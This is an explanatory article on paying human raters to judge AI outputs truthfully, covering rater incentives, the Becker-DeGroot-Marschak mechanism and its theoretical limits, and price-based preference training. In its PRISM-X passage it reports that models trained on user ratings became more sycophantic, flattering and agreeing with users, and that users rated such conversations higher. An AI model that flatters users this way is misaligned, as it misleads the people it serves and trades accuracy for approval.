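# Paying human raters to judge AI outputs truthfully: the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism and its limits when quality cannot be verified

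## Why it is hard to pay raters for judgements nobody can check

Companies that build AI systems pay large numbers of people, called raters, to judge what those systems produce. A rater reads an answer to a question, or two competing answers, and reports how good they seem. The requester, meaning whoever pays the raters, then trains the system on these reports or uses them to decide how well it works. The requester usually needs raters because it has no way to look up the right verdict.

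Economists face a similar problem when they want to learn what a mug is worth to a shopper, since only she knows. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) mechanism compares the price she states with a randomly drawn one, in a way that makes it best for her to state the mug's true worth to her. It is much less clear whether a similar guarantee holds for judgements of AI outputs, and the answer depends on what raters do in practice.

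### What raters report and what they earn

Often the report is a comparison. The rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe two routes from such picks to a trained model. On one route the developer fits a reward model, a separate model that gives every response a score r, so that the responses people preferred tend to score higher. The usual formula for the chance that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is

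e^r1 / (e^r1 + e^r2)

Two responses with equal scores each have a one-half chance of being picked, and a one-point lead raises the chance to about 73%. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score well, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation instead skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Both methods fit a model to the raters' picks, so bad picks directly affect training.

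Other raters give scores. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), participants in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, rated up to four opening responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with the underlying 1–100 number hidden from them. Researchers also use scores to evaluate models. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI work from people with experience of the job in question, who scored each output from 1 to 9 by how a hypothetical manager would see it. They counted a score of 7 or more as usable without edits, and by that measure the models succeeded on 60% of tasks. This figure summarises what raters reported, so it is too high if they scored too generously.

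A third job is judging correctness, which is a matter of fact even if nobody involved knows the answer. Fortune (2023) reported that Google contract workers without specific expertise were assessing answers on medication doses and state laws, with deadlines as short as three minutes.

Raters' pay seldom depends on the quality of their judgements. Flat rates are common, according to *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement among annotators, and they lower the effective wage of anyone who works slowly or carefully. At 50 cents a task, a rater who spends two minutes on each earns $15 an hour, and one who spends five minutes earns $6. Hourly pay does not remove the problem if the employer caps the time per task. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers, 69% of respondents had an average estimated time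 to meet, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker described reviewing a video for ten minutes and getting paid for five, which halves the effective wage for thorough work. A union and an advocacy group ran this survey and recruited partly through worker networks, so the percentages may not hold for the whole workforce. The incentive to rush doesn't depend on those percentages, though, because the requester sees the rater's report and perhaps the time taken, but not how carefully the rater read.

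### Careless, dishonest and mistaken reports

A rater's private judgement (called a signal in the technical literature) is what the rater concludes after reading an output and before deciding what to report. A report can go wrong before or after the rater forms this judgement.

A careless rater never forms a private judgement. In Liu and colleagues' model, a rater's label follows the population's preferences on samples the rater treats carefully and is a coin flip on the rest. Suppose 90% of people would prefer response A and a rater is careful half the time. That rater then picks A with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, so the reward model is trained on labels that understate the preference. This can happen without malice, and Liu and colleagues attribute it to things like exhaustion, lack of expertise and the absence of monitoring.

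A dishonest rater reports something other than their private judgement. Liu and colleagues point to earlier work on raters who misreport to pull the combined result towards their own preferences. Another motive is to stay in good standing. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 86% of respondents found the metrics for doing so somewhat or very unclear. A rater in that position who thinks an answer is flawed, but suspects that the quality checker will like it, has a reason to call it sound.

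Some raters read carefully and report exactly what they think, but are still wrong. Google's contractors were once told to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or maths, according to an Android Authority article on Gemini. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google changed the policy in late 2024 and encouraged raters to judge the parts they did understand. More than four in five of the workers the two groups surveyed said that at least once a month they got tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

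These failures look the same to the requester, who in each case gets back a flawed answer marked "sound", but they need different remedies. Money might give a careless rater a reason to read the answer and a dishonest rater a reason to report their real opinion, but no payment rule will teach a rater the tax law they need during the task.

Checking whether raters agree doesn't help much either. High agreement shows that raters apply a scheme consistently, but *Counting on Consensus* warns that it can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines. Tight deadlines can also raise agreement, because hurried raters rely on the same superficial cues. Low agreement is ambiguous too, because preference questions often have no correct answer and two careful raters can want different things.

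### What it means for honesty to pay

A report is truthful if it matches the rater's private judgement, even if that judgement is mistaken. For example, a rater might read an answer about deducting a home office, find nothing wrong with it and mark it sound. That report is truthful even if the answer misstates the law.

A payment rule is incentive-compatible when people do best by reporting truthfully. For example, a car insurer might give a discount for low mileage, read the odometer at the end of the year, and charge a penalty to anyone who understated their mileage. Drivers then do best by reporting their real mileage. If the insurer stops reading the odometer, every driver has a reason to understate, and the rule is no longer incentive-compatible.

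"Best" can mean two different things here, and it matters which one a designer has achieved. In the stronger sense, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as any other choice, whatever other people do. The standard illustration is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to you. If you bid $120, the outcome changes only when the highest rival bid is between $100 and $120, and then you pay more than the painting is worth to you. If you bid $80, the outcome changes only when the highest rival bid is between $80 and $100, and then you lose a painting you could have bought for less than it is worth to you. So you should bid $100, and you can work this out without predicting what anyone else will bid.

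The weaker meaning requires only a truthful equilibrium, in which honesty is each person's best choice if the others are honest too. For example, an investigator separately questions two people who both got a clear look at a car, and pays each of them $10 if they name the same colour. Each witness should tell the truth if the other will, but if the other is going to say "red" regardless, the best answer is "red", whatever colour the car was. The payment rule therefore doesn't guarantee that the witnesses will reach the truthful equilibrium.

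Finally, every payment needs a settlement, the event or number that determines the amount. A bet on a horse settles when the race ends, and the mileage discount settles on the odometer reading. The natural settlement for a verdict on a tax answer would be an audit or a court ruling, but that might take four years or never happen, so a requester who wants to pay this week has to base the payment on something else.

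### Whether there is a judgement to report

All these definitions assume that a rater who reads carefully ends up with a private judgement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that this holds for much of the data behind RLHF. They start from Converse's 1964 survey finding that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many of them seemed to have no opinion and to have supplied one to be cooperative.

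Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where one person had rated two very similar items. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports 68,371 scored responses from 1,500 people. For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had the same 100 people rate 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20%), and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 were (36%). The PRISM share rises to about 55% in a robustness check with a far larger pool of pairs, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

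One PRISM participant scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. One PluriHarms participant gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. Among 44 inconsistencies on identical PRISM items, the authors classed 25 as "non-attitudes", where the content gave no basis for a preference, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. That classification is a matter of interpretation. PRISM participants also rated opening responses alongside up to three others, so a greeting's score could plausibly drop from 100 to 50 because the others shown with it were better.

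The most consequential finding concerns what happens when the inconsistent raters are left out. For each PluriHarms rater, Ghafouri and colleagues took the spread of the ratings within a harm theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided it by the spread they would expect from a random handful of that person's ratings. Raters below the median on this ratio gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than raters above it. The authors then simulated small panels of five raters, with a majority vote on whether a prompt scored above 50. Filtering out the high-inconsistency raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. (Their appendix puts the flips at 17 prompts, which would be 11% of the full 150, so the percentage presumably rests on a smaller set.)

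This is good evidence that the choice of raters changes the labels, but weaker evidence that the filtered labels are better. Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from benign to plainly harmful, so a discerning rater who scores a mild privacy question at 10 and a vicious one at 90 will have a wide spread within the privacy theme and therefore score worse on the ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model, and they grant that judgements between clearly better and clearly worse responses probably rest on stable preferences.

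This is still a serious worry for anyone designing payments, because paying people to report a private judgement they don't have produces nothing useful, and may well produce a number that looks confident. The problem should be smallest where the question has a right answer and raters have some ability to see it, which is a good reason to work with such a case.

### An example with numbers

Suppose an AI system answers tax questions and 80% of its answers are sound. To any given rater an answer looks either sound or flawed. A sound answer looks sound to 90% of raters. A flawed one still looks sound to 40% of them, because a wrong threshold in a confident paragraph is easy to miss. Raters know these rates, and once the quality of an answer is fixed, one rater's impression has no bearing on another's. (Raters who had all learned from the same outdated guide would break that last assumption.)

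Take 1,000 answers, of which 800 are sound and 200 flawed. A rater who reads them all will think they see a flaw in 10% of the sound ones, which is 80, and in 60% of the flawed ones, which is 120. So of the 200 answers that look flawed, 80 are in fact sound. Written as Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer is sound, given that this rater sees a flaw, is

(0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.40

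If the rater sees no flaw, the same calculation gives 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90.

Now ask the rater what somebody else will say about the same answer, assuming that the other person reads it and reports truthfully. A rater who sees a flaw gives the answer a 0.40 chance of being sound, in which case the other rater calls it sound with probability 0.90, and a 0.60 chance of being flawed, in which case the other rater calls it sound with probability 0.40:

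0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60

For a rater who sees no flaw the sum is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.85.

| What the rater sees | Chance that the answer is sound | Chance that another rater calls it sound |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| No flaw | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Reading the answers improves accuracy only slightly here. A rater who marks every answer "sound" without opening it is right 80% of the time, while a careful rater who reports what they see is right 84% of the time (0.72 + 0.12). But the careful rater catches 60% of the flawed answers, and the other rater catches none.

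Before reading the answer, a rater would put both chances in the table at 0.80. After seeing a flaw, the rater thinks the answer is probably wrong, with a 0.40 chance of being sound, but that the next reader will probably still call it sound, with a chance of 0.60.

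## How the BDM mechanism makes one valuation truthful

Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published the mechanism in 1964 in "Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method". When a shopper is asked what a mug is worth to her, her answer is hard to trust. If she has to pay the figure she names, she will name a low one. If she pays nothing, she has no reason to think hard about it, and Tymula, Woelbert and Glimcher (2013), in *Flexible valuations for consumer goods as measured by the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism*, note that such answers are sometimes too high. Under BDM, the shopper names a figure, but a random draw sets the price she pays.

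### Buying and selling

Suppose a requester offers a rater a month's access to an AI tool. The buying version goes like this:

1. The requester announces the possible prices, say anything from $0 to $10.
2. The rater states the most they would pay. This is their bid.
3. A random device picks a price from the range.
4. If the price is at or below the bid, the rater buys the access and pays the price that came up, which is usually less than the bid. If the price is above the bid, the rater buys nothing and pays nothing.

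In the selling version, the rater already has the access and states the least they would take to give it up. If the random offer is at least that much, they give up the access and receive the whole offer. Otherwise they keep the access. *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 1991) describes this version for gambles, where a person who doesn't sell plays the gamble. Experimenters use it to find the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that a person likes as much as the gamble.

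### Why the true value is the best bid

The bid affects whether the rater buys, but not the price. Call the rater's true value v, the bid b and the price p. To see why the rater does best by bidding v, suppose that b is above v.

- If p is at or below v, the rater buys at p, exactly as they would have with an honest bid.
- If p is above b, the rater buys nothing, and an honest bid would have had the same result.
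- If p is above v but no higher than b, the rater pays p for something worth only v and loses p − v. An honest bid would have avoided the purchase.

Now suppose the rater bids an amount b that is below v. If the price p is at or below b, the rater buys, just as they would have with a bid of v. If p is above v, they don't buy with either bid. If p falls between b and v, the rater misses a purchase that would have gained them v − p.

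A wrong bid therefore never does better than v, and for some prices it does worse. Bidding the true value is a dominant strategy, and the rater doesn't need to know how likely each price is to see this. The same argument applies in reverse to the selling version. For example, someone who asks $5 for access worth $3 to them will turn down an offer of $4.

This is also why $100 was the right bid for the painting in the sealed-bid auction. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed that the winner pay the second-highest bid. *Loss Aversion, Expectations and Anchoring in the BDM Mechanism* (Vassilopoulos, Drichoutis and Nayga, 2018) describes BDM as strategically equivalent to such an auction against one unknown bidder, with the random price taking the place of the rival's bid.

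Vickrey also analysed the Dutch auction, in which the auctioneer lowers the price until somebody accepts it. The winner pays that price, so waiting longer increases a bidder's gain from winning but reduces their chance of winning, and the best time to accept depends on what rivals will do. If there are two bidders, and each one's value is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to the same maximum, each should accept at half their value. The same calculation applies if a requester runs BDM but charges the rater their bid instead of the drawn price. For a rater who values the access at $3, a bid of b wins with probability b/10 and gains 3 − b, so the expected gain is largest at a bid of $1.50.

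The rater also must not know the price in advance. Goethe tried something like BDM in 1797, when he left a sealed reserve price for a new poem with his lawyer and asked a publisher for an offer. If the offer was above the reserve, the publisher would get the poem and pay only the reserve. The lawyer told the publisher the reserve, so Goethe never found out what the poem was worth to the publisher. An honest offer would still have served the publisher as well as any other, but every offer above the reserve would have bought the poem at the same price.

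### What a wrong bid costs

Suppose the access is worth $3 to the rater and every price from $0 to $10 is equally likely. Ten evenly spaced prices can represent the full range because they give the same averages.

| Price that comes up | Gain from bidding $1 | Gain from bidding $3 | Gain from bidding $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| $1.50 | 0 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| $2.50 | 0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
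| $3.50 | 0 | 0 | −$0.50 |
| $4.50 | 0 | 0 | −$1.50 |
| $5.50 to $9.50 (five prices) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | $0.25 | $0.45 | $0.25 |

A rater who bids $1 misses two good purchases, and one who bids $5 makes two bad ones. Bidding too low or too high in this way costs the rater 20 cents on average.

There is a simple formula for this cost. A wrong bid matters only if the price lands between the bid and the true value. If R is the width of the price range and every price in it is equally likely, the chance of that is |b − v| / R. When it happens, the loss can be anything from zero to |b − v|, and on average it is half of |b − v|. Multiplying the two gives

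expected loss = (b − v)² / (2R)

For the $5 bid this is 2² / (2 × 10), or 20 cents. The formula holds if the bid and the value are both within the range.

Because the error is squared, small errors cost very little. A rater who bids $2.50 instead of $3 loses 1.25 cents, while one who bids $10 loses $2.45. Errors cost even less when the price range is wider. With prices from $0 to $100, the $5 bid costs 2 cents. The dominance proof holds in all these cases, but it only establishes that honesty is best, and a rater may not care about a two-cent difference.

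The prices don't have to be equally likely. According to Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, any draw works in theory if every price has some chance of coming up. The requester can make errors near people's likely values more expensive by drawing prices in that range more often, but this also makes the procedure harder to explain.

### The same mechanism as a list of choices

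According to Healy, experimenters often find BDM confusing to explain. They often describe it as a kind of auction, or as payments that depend on random numbers, but he thinks a list of questions is simpler. You choose between a cheeseburger and one cent, then between a cheeseburger and two cents, and so on for 2,000 questions, up to $20. The experimenter then picks one question at random and gives you whatever you chose on it. You would presumably choose the cheeseburger at first and the money later on, so you can save time by stating the amount at which you would switch, which is your value for the cheeseburger.

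The rater's bid for the AI tool works the same way. Each price in the table above amounts to the question "Would you buy access at this price?", and a rater who bids $3 answers yes for the first three prices and no for the other seven.

Azrieli, Chambers and Healy published a different proof in 2018 that answering honestly is best in this form. Healy's note illustrates the idea with six questions. Suppose you lie on the third and answer the other five honestly. If the random draw picks the third question, you get the option you like less, and otherwise you get exactly what you would have got by answering them all honestly. Lying on more questions only adds more draws that give you the worse option. Honest answers therefore dominate dishonest ones, meaning that you do at least as well with them whichever question is drawn.

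To conclude from this that people will behave honestly, Azrieli, Chambers and Healy need one assumption, which they call monotonicity. It means that if one random payment dominates another in this way, the person prefers it. This assumption is weaker than expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, in which a person ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average utility of their outcomes. People who violate expected utility theory can still satisfy monotonicity, and BDM works on those who do.

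### The conditions behind the guarantee

Both proofs describe an idealised trade. For the guarantee to hold in practice, four things have to be true:

- the drawn price does not depend on what the person reports;
- the trade really happens;
- the report has no other consequence for the person;
- the value of the good to the person does not depend on the mechanism.

A requester can break the rule about prices without charging anyone their own bid. Suppose the requester runs the procedure every month and centres each month's price range on the previous month's bids. A rater who bids low this month then makes the access cheaper next month, and so has a reason to understate its value. Vickrey described the same difficulty for a public agency that tries to set a competitive price from buyers' and sellers' reports, because both have a reason to understate their demand or supply to try to move the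 price.

If the trade never happens, every bid has the same result and the rater has no reason to bid honestly. But the requester doesn't have to carry out every trade. Paying one randomly chosen person adds another random draw, and Healy notes that under monotonicity honesty remains the best choice, though the incentive is weaker. If the requester completes the sale for one rater in 50, the average cost of the $5 bid falls from 20 cents to 0.4 cents.

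Even a small incentive outside the BDM trade can shift a bid substantially, because misreporting costs the rater so little. Suppose a rater whose true value is $3 believes that the requester will use the bids to decide whether to give everyone free access, and that each extra dollar bid is worth 10 cents in better odds of that happening. Raising the bid from $3 to $4 costs an average of 5 cents in the BDM trade and brings in 10 cents outside it. The best bid is v + kR, where v is the true value, k is the outside benefit per dollar bid, and R is the highest possible price. Here that is 3 + 0.10 × 10 = $4, which is $1 above the true value. If prices ran up to $100, the same incentive would raise the best bid by $10.

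The requester can check these three conditions or arrange for them to hold. It is harder to check that the mechanism leaves the rater's valuation unchanged, because that valuation is in the rater's head. Tymula and colleagues mention one way this requirement can fail, which is that people who are unsure what a good is worth may take the range of prices as a hint about its quality. A rater who sees prices up to $50 might reasonably decide that the tool is better than they thought. A deeper problem can affect even people who know exactly what they think of the good.

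### Karni and Safra's objection for lotteries

In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists and economists studied a puzzle called preference reversal. People chose between a gamble with a good chance of a modest prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many picked the safer gamble but put a higher selling price on the riskier one. This looks incoherent, because the gamble you prefer should also be worth more to you.

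Karni and Safra (1987), in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, showed that a person with coherent preferences could show preference reversals in these experiments, because many of them used BDM to get the selling prices. They proved that BDM elicits the certainty equivalents of gambles if and only if the person's preferences fit expected utility theory.

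An example shows how it can fail. Suppose you own a ticket with an 80% chance of paying $45. You like knowing what you'll get, so you would swap it for $30 in cash, but you wouldn't take less than $28. A requester runs the selling version with a random offer that has a 25% chance of being $30 and is otherwise $0. If you honestly ask for $28, you sell the ticket when the offer is $30 and keep it otherwise, which gives you a 25% chance of $30, a 60% chance of $45 and a 15% chance of nothing. If you ask for $31, you always keep the ticket, which gives you an 80% chance of $45 and a 20% chance of nothing.

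Stating your honest price of $30 no longer guarantees you the certainty that made $30 attractive. You face a gamble either way, with an average payout of $34.50 if you are honest and $36 if you hold out. You might well prefer to hold out and state a price above $30, even though you would gladly take $30 in a straight swap.

Expected utility theory rules this out through its independence axiom. If you prefer $30 to the ticket, the axiom requires you also to prefer a one-quarter chance of $30 to a one-quarter chance of the ticket, as long as the other three-quarters chance gives the same outcome in both cases. Many theories of choice drop this axiom. Loomes and colleagues explain that for every such theory in the class Karni and Safra considered, BDM prices will rank some pair of lotteries in the wrong order.

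BDM may not have caused all the reversals. Loomes and colleagues ran an experiment using only choices between pairs of gambles, with no selling prices, and still found people systematically choosing in circles: B over A, C over B, and A over C. They also cite an experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman that used a different incentive scheme and found substantial reversals. But Karni and Safra's theorem about what BDM can measure doesn't depend on what causes preference reversal.

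In the example, you would hold out for $31 only if you merged the requester's draw and the ticket's draw into one set of overall chances, a step known as the reduction of compound lotteries. Someone who instead thinks "if the offer turns out to be $30, would I rather have the money or the ticket?" will answer honestly, however much they like certainty. Such a person satisfies monotonicity, so Azrieli, Chambers and Healy's result applies to them.

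Their result therefore rebuts the claim that BDM works only on people who obey expected utility, but it doesn't show that BDM works for everybody. As Healy points out, when the things on offer are lotteries, monotonicity and reduction together imply expected utility. A person who multiplies out the chances but violates expected utility therefore can't satisfy monotonicity, and Healy advises distrusting the mechanism if you think people are like that. A similar problem can arise in any scheme that has raters bet on whether an answer is sound, because the odds are unknown. Raters who dislike unknown odds and don't care whether the random draw comes before or after the uncertain event can't satisfy monotonicity either.

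The mechanism can fail even when sellers don't multiply out the probabilities. In a 1988 paper that Loomes and colleagues summarise, Segal considered a seller who splits the situation into two stages: first whether the random offer will reach their price, and then how large the offer will be if it does. The seller replaces each second-stage gamble with its certainty equivalent instead of merging the stages. Segal showed by example that this seller may also put the higher price on the gamble they like less. The seller is still grouping offers together, whereas monotonicity requires treating each possible offer separately.

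Whether real people take the questions one at a time probably depends on how the requester presents them. Healy reports an experiment with Brown in which people answered truthfully when each question had its own screen, but not when they saw the whole list at once.

### Horowitz's objection for ordinary goods

Horowitz argued in 2006, in *The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism is not necessarily incentive compatible, even for non-random goods*, that BDM may not elicit truthful bids even when the good isn't a lottery, such as a month's access to an AI tool. A bidder doesn't know whether they will get the good or what they will pay. As Tymula and colleagues explain the argument, if a person cares about that uncertainty in itself, their best bid can differ from their true value, meaning the most they would pay if both the purchase and the price were certain.

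Disappointment can make a rater better off bidding below their true value. Suppose the rater who would pay up to $3 for the access in a shop dislikes missing out in a random draw, and dislikes it more the better their chances were. We can treat this disappointment as a loss of $1 times their chance of getting the access. If prices are spread evenly from $0 to $10, an honest bid of $3 has a 30% chance of success, so the rater has a 70% chance of a disappointment equivalent to losing 30 cents. This reduces their average gain from 45 cents to 24 cents. A bid of $2.50 has an average gain of 43.75 cents and an expected disappointment of 18.75 cents, which leaves 25 cents, the most any bid can achieve. If the requester widens the range to $0 to $20, the best bid drops to about $2.22 even though the rater's true value is still $3, because the best bid now also depends on which prices are possible.

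*Do Auction Bids Betray Expectations-Based Reference Dependent Preferences* proves a similar result for people who are loss-averse relative to what they expected to get. In a slightly modified BDM auction, they bid less over a large range of values when their chance of winning is lower. In BDM itself, they bid less than the good is worth to them.

Azrieli, Chambers and Healy's theorem doesn't refute this, because the disappointed rater violates its assumption. At a price of $2.75, the rater is better off buying, which the $3 bid does and the $2.50 bid doesn't, so the $3 bid dominates price by price. The rater prefers the $2.50 bid anyway, because how they feel about one price depends on the others that might have come up. For an ordinary good, the theorem narrows the argument to whether people care enough about those other prices to change their bids.

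Some evidence suggests that price ranges affect bids, but it doesn't clearly show that disappointment is the reason. Tymula and colleagues had 27 volunteers bid for a backpack, an iPod and a pair of headphones, in about 140 rounds each on average. In every round, one price between $1 and $50 had a 51% chance of coming up, and each of the other prices had a 1% chance. The participants knew which price was the likely one, and all had passed a test on the rules. The likely price should not have affected their bids, but when it was within $3.35 of a person's average bid for the good, each extra dollar in it raised the bid by about 41 cents. Over all rounds, the effect was only 9 cents.

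Mistakes cost people little in this experiment. Someone who valued the backpack at $20 and bid $22 when $22 was the likely price stood to lose about a dollar in that round, but only one randomly chosen round counted, so the average loss was under a cent. That may explain why people let their bids drift from their valuations, but not why the bids drifted towards the likely price. The direction is also hard to reconcile with the disappointment explanation, under which a higher likely price should lower bids because it generally makes the good harder to get. Vassilopoulos and colleagues note that the results of this and several similar studies are the opposite of what expectations-based loss aversion predicts.

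One explanation is that two effects work in opposite directions. Vassilopoulos and colleagues had 300 Greek students bid for a university mug and drew numbers that stood for prices, to vary the chance of getting the mug separately from the highest price shown. Bids responded both to expectations about getting the mug and to the highest price, which seems to have served as an anchor. In an ordinary BDM trade, the chance of getting the item and the highest price change together, so a requester who wants to compare bids from two groups of raters should at least show both groups the same prices, with the same chance of each being drawn.

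## Deciding what a rater's price is supposed to measure

A BDM trade shows only what the item on sale is worth to the rater, even when the trade meets every condition in the last section. A requester who wants to know whether tax answers are sound therefore has to choose what to sell, and there are four main options.

| What the price is for | What a truthful price shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
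| Using the answer | How much the rater expects to gain from having it | Whether that expectation is right, and what anyone else would gain |
| Swapping one response for a better one | How strongly the rater prefers the better one | Whether either response is any good |
| The work of rating | The least pay for which the rater would do it | What the rater thinks of the answers |
| A claim that pays if the answer is sound | How likely the rater thinks it is that the answer is sound | How useful the answer is, and whether the rater is right |

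### Why an honest price can be wrong about quality

Suppose a rater has a home office to deduct and could use one of the AI system's answers for their own tax return. They can read it on the screen, but they only get to keep it, with all its worked figures, if they buy it. A sound answer would save them $5 worth of time, and a flawed one would cost them $5 in corrections. If they see no flaw, they give the answer a 0.90 chance of being sound, so on average it is worth

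0.90 × $5 − 0.10 × $5 = $4

If they see a flaw, the same sum comes to −$1, and they bid nothing.

Suppose an answer is flawed but looks sound to 40% of raters, each of whom does best by bidding $4 for it. These bids are truthful because they match what the raters believe the answer is worth to them. BDM gives raters a reason not to misstate that value, but it can't correct their mistake about the answer's quality.

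The prices still carry some information about quality, since the average bid over many raters is $3.60 for a sound answer and $1.60 for a flawed one. But all of that information comes from the raters' ability to spot flaws, and the requester could learn just as much by counting the raters who see no flaw. An unusually persuasive flawed answer that looked sound to 90% of raters would also get an average bid of $3.60.

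Someone who will file the return has a reason to read the answer closely, since they will bear the $5 loss. But most paid raters have no use for the answer. A rater who doesn't own a farm may truthfully price a perfect answer about depreciating farm equipment at zero, and the requester learns nothing about the answer's quality from that price.

The price people would pay to use a model can also reflect qualities they like that have little to do with accuracy. In 2025, *PRISM-X* invited back 530 PRISM participants to talk with four language models without knowing which was which. Participants rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each model, up to $10. Compared with a standard model, they bid an average of 43 cents more for a version trained on PRISM ratings and adapted to the individual user, 33 cents more for a version trained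 on everyone's pooled ratings, and 22 cents less for a model given information about the user only in its prompt. The ratings put the four models in the same order.

The researchers also had an AI grader score the conversations for various traits. The two models trained on PRISM ratings were more sycophantic than the others (they flattered users and agreed with them too readily). After adjusting for length, people rated conversations about 2 points higher for each extra point on a 10-point sycophancy scale. Specific, tailored content raised ratings about twice as much. Each extra 100 characters in an opening response also multiplied its odds of being people's favourite by 1.57.

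The researchers related the traits to ratings and choices, not to bids, so this isn't direct evidence that people pay for flattery. But a person's highest bid and highest rating went to the same model 72% of the time, so people probably bid more for some of the same traits. Nobody measured accuracy, and many of the conversations were about values or emotional wellbeing, where there is often no right answer.

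### Paying for the difference between two responses

A requester can also ask what a rater would pay to replace the worse of two responses with the better one. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that developers need this kind of cardinal data, which measures how much better the preferred response is, because ordinal data records only which response the rater picked. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error in one answer, while model B improves the style of two others. B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, A is far better overall.

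Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only picks can always find the model its developer likes best. Their proof considers two developers who agree about which response is better on every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more. Both produce the same picks, so any such method must give them the same model, even when they want different ones.

The formula in the first section, which turns picks into scores, doesn't solve this problem. It infers the gap between two scores from how often people pick one response over the other. Nearly everyone would pick correct medical advice over dangerous advice, but they would also pick a response without a spelling mistake over the same response with one, so the formula would treat the two improvements as equally large. Most datasets also have only one comparison for each pair of responses, so there is no frequency to measure.

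This is a good argument for asking about size, but it doesn't show that raters will get the sizes right. Whitfill and Slocum favor defining the best model as the one the developer prefers, so the raters' prices have to reflect the developer's priorities. A rater who doesn't notice that the medical advice is dangerous won't put a high price on correcting it.

To train on prices, Whitfill and Slocum change what the reward model has to fit. Call the prompt x, the worse response y, the better response y′, and the price of moving from one to the other w. The reward model gives each response a score r, and training minimises the sum over all pairs of

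(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

If the price is 5 and the scores currently differ by 2, the error is (5 − 2)² = 9, and training pushes the scores apart until they differ by about 5. The rest works as in ordinary RLHF.

They also adapt direct preference optimisation, which scores a response by dividing the model's current probability of giving it by the probability before training, taking the logarithm, and multiplying by a constant, β. Training again pushes the difference between the two scores towards w.

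Money is a convenient unit because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, provided an extra dollar matters equally to the rater at any level of spending. Raters may differ in how freely they name large sums, so Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each rater's prices by their standard deviation.

Five hired raters, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, judged over 25,000 pairs of responses. For each pair, they picked the better response and entered the most they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the other. This took them roughly 6–10% longer than only picking the better one. Only one rater judged each pair in the training data. On a small separate set, the raters agreed about 67% of the time.

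The table compares training on picks with training on prices.

| Measure | Trained on picks | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the model the rater prefers overall | 83.29% | 90.27% |
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
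| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 33.3% | 33.7% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 56.7% | 56.4% |

The first row comes from a simplified experiment with two models that differed on only three prompts, so that a rater could judge each model as a whole. The two methods selected different models in 48 of 401 cases. In 92% of those 48 cases, the rater liked the model selected by the price-based method at least as much as the other model, compared with 33% for the pick-based method. (The figures add up to more than 100% because some raters liked both models equally.) Each rater supplied both the prices and the overall verdict, so this is decent evidence that people's prices fit their own priorities better than their picks do, but not that those priorities are correct. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of the experiment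 and expanded the one that looked promising, which may make the gap look larger than it is.

The other rows come from training a real language model. Both methods ranked the preferred response higher only about half the time, little better than chance. The price-based method did better on pairs with high prices and worse on differences of style, as it should if it concentrates on what matters. But these results depend on the training settings. With a smaller β, the price-based method ranked the preferred response higher 65% of the time, and with a larger β, both methods did so only 34% of the time.

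The scores on factual tests barely changed. Whitfill and Slocum expected this, because training on preferences mostly changes which responses a model tends to give and doesn't teach it new facts. For a requester who wants more accurate tax answers, the better Arena-Hard result isn't a sign of progress, because Arena-Hard measures which of two responses a judge prefers.

They also ran a simulation in which an existing reward model replaced the raters and its exact score differences were used as prices. The model trained on these prices scored 50% higher on average than one trained on picks. Real prices are much noisier, so this is probably closer to the best the method could do.

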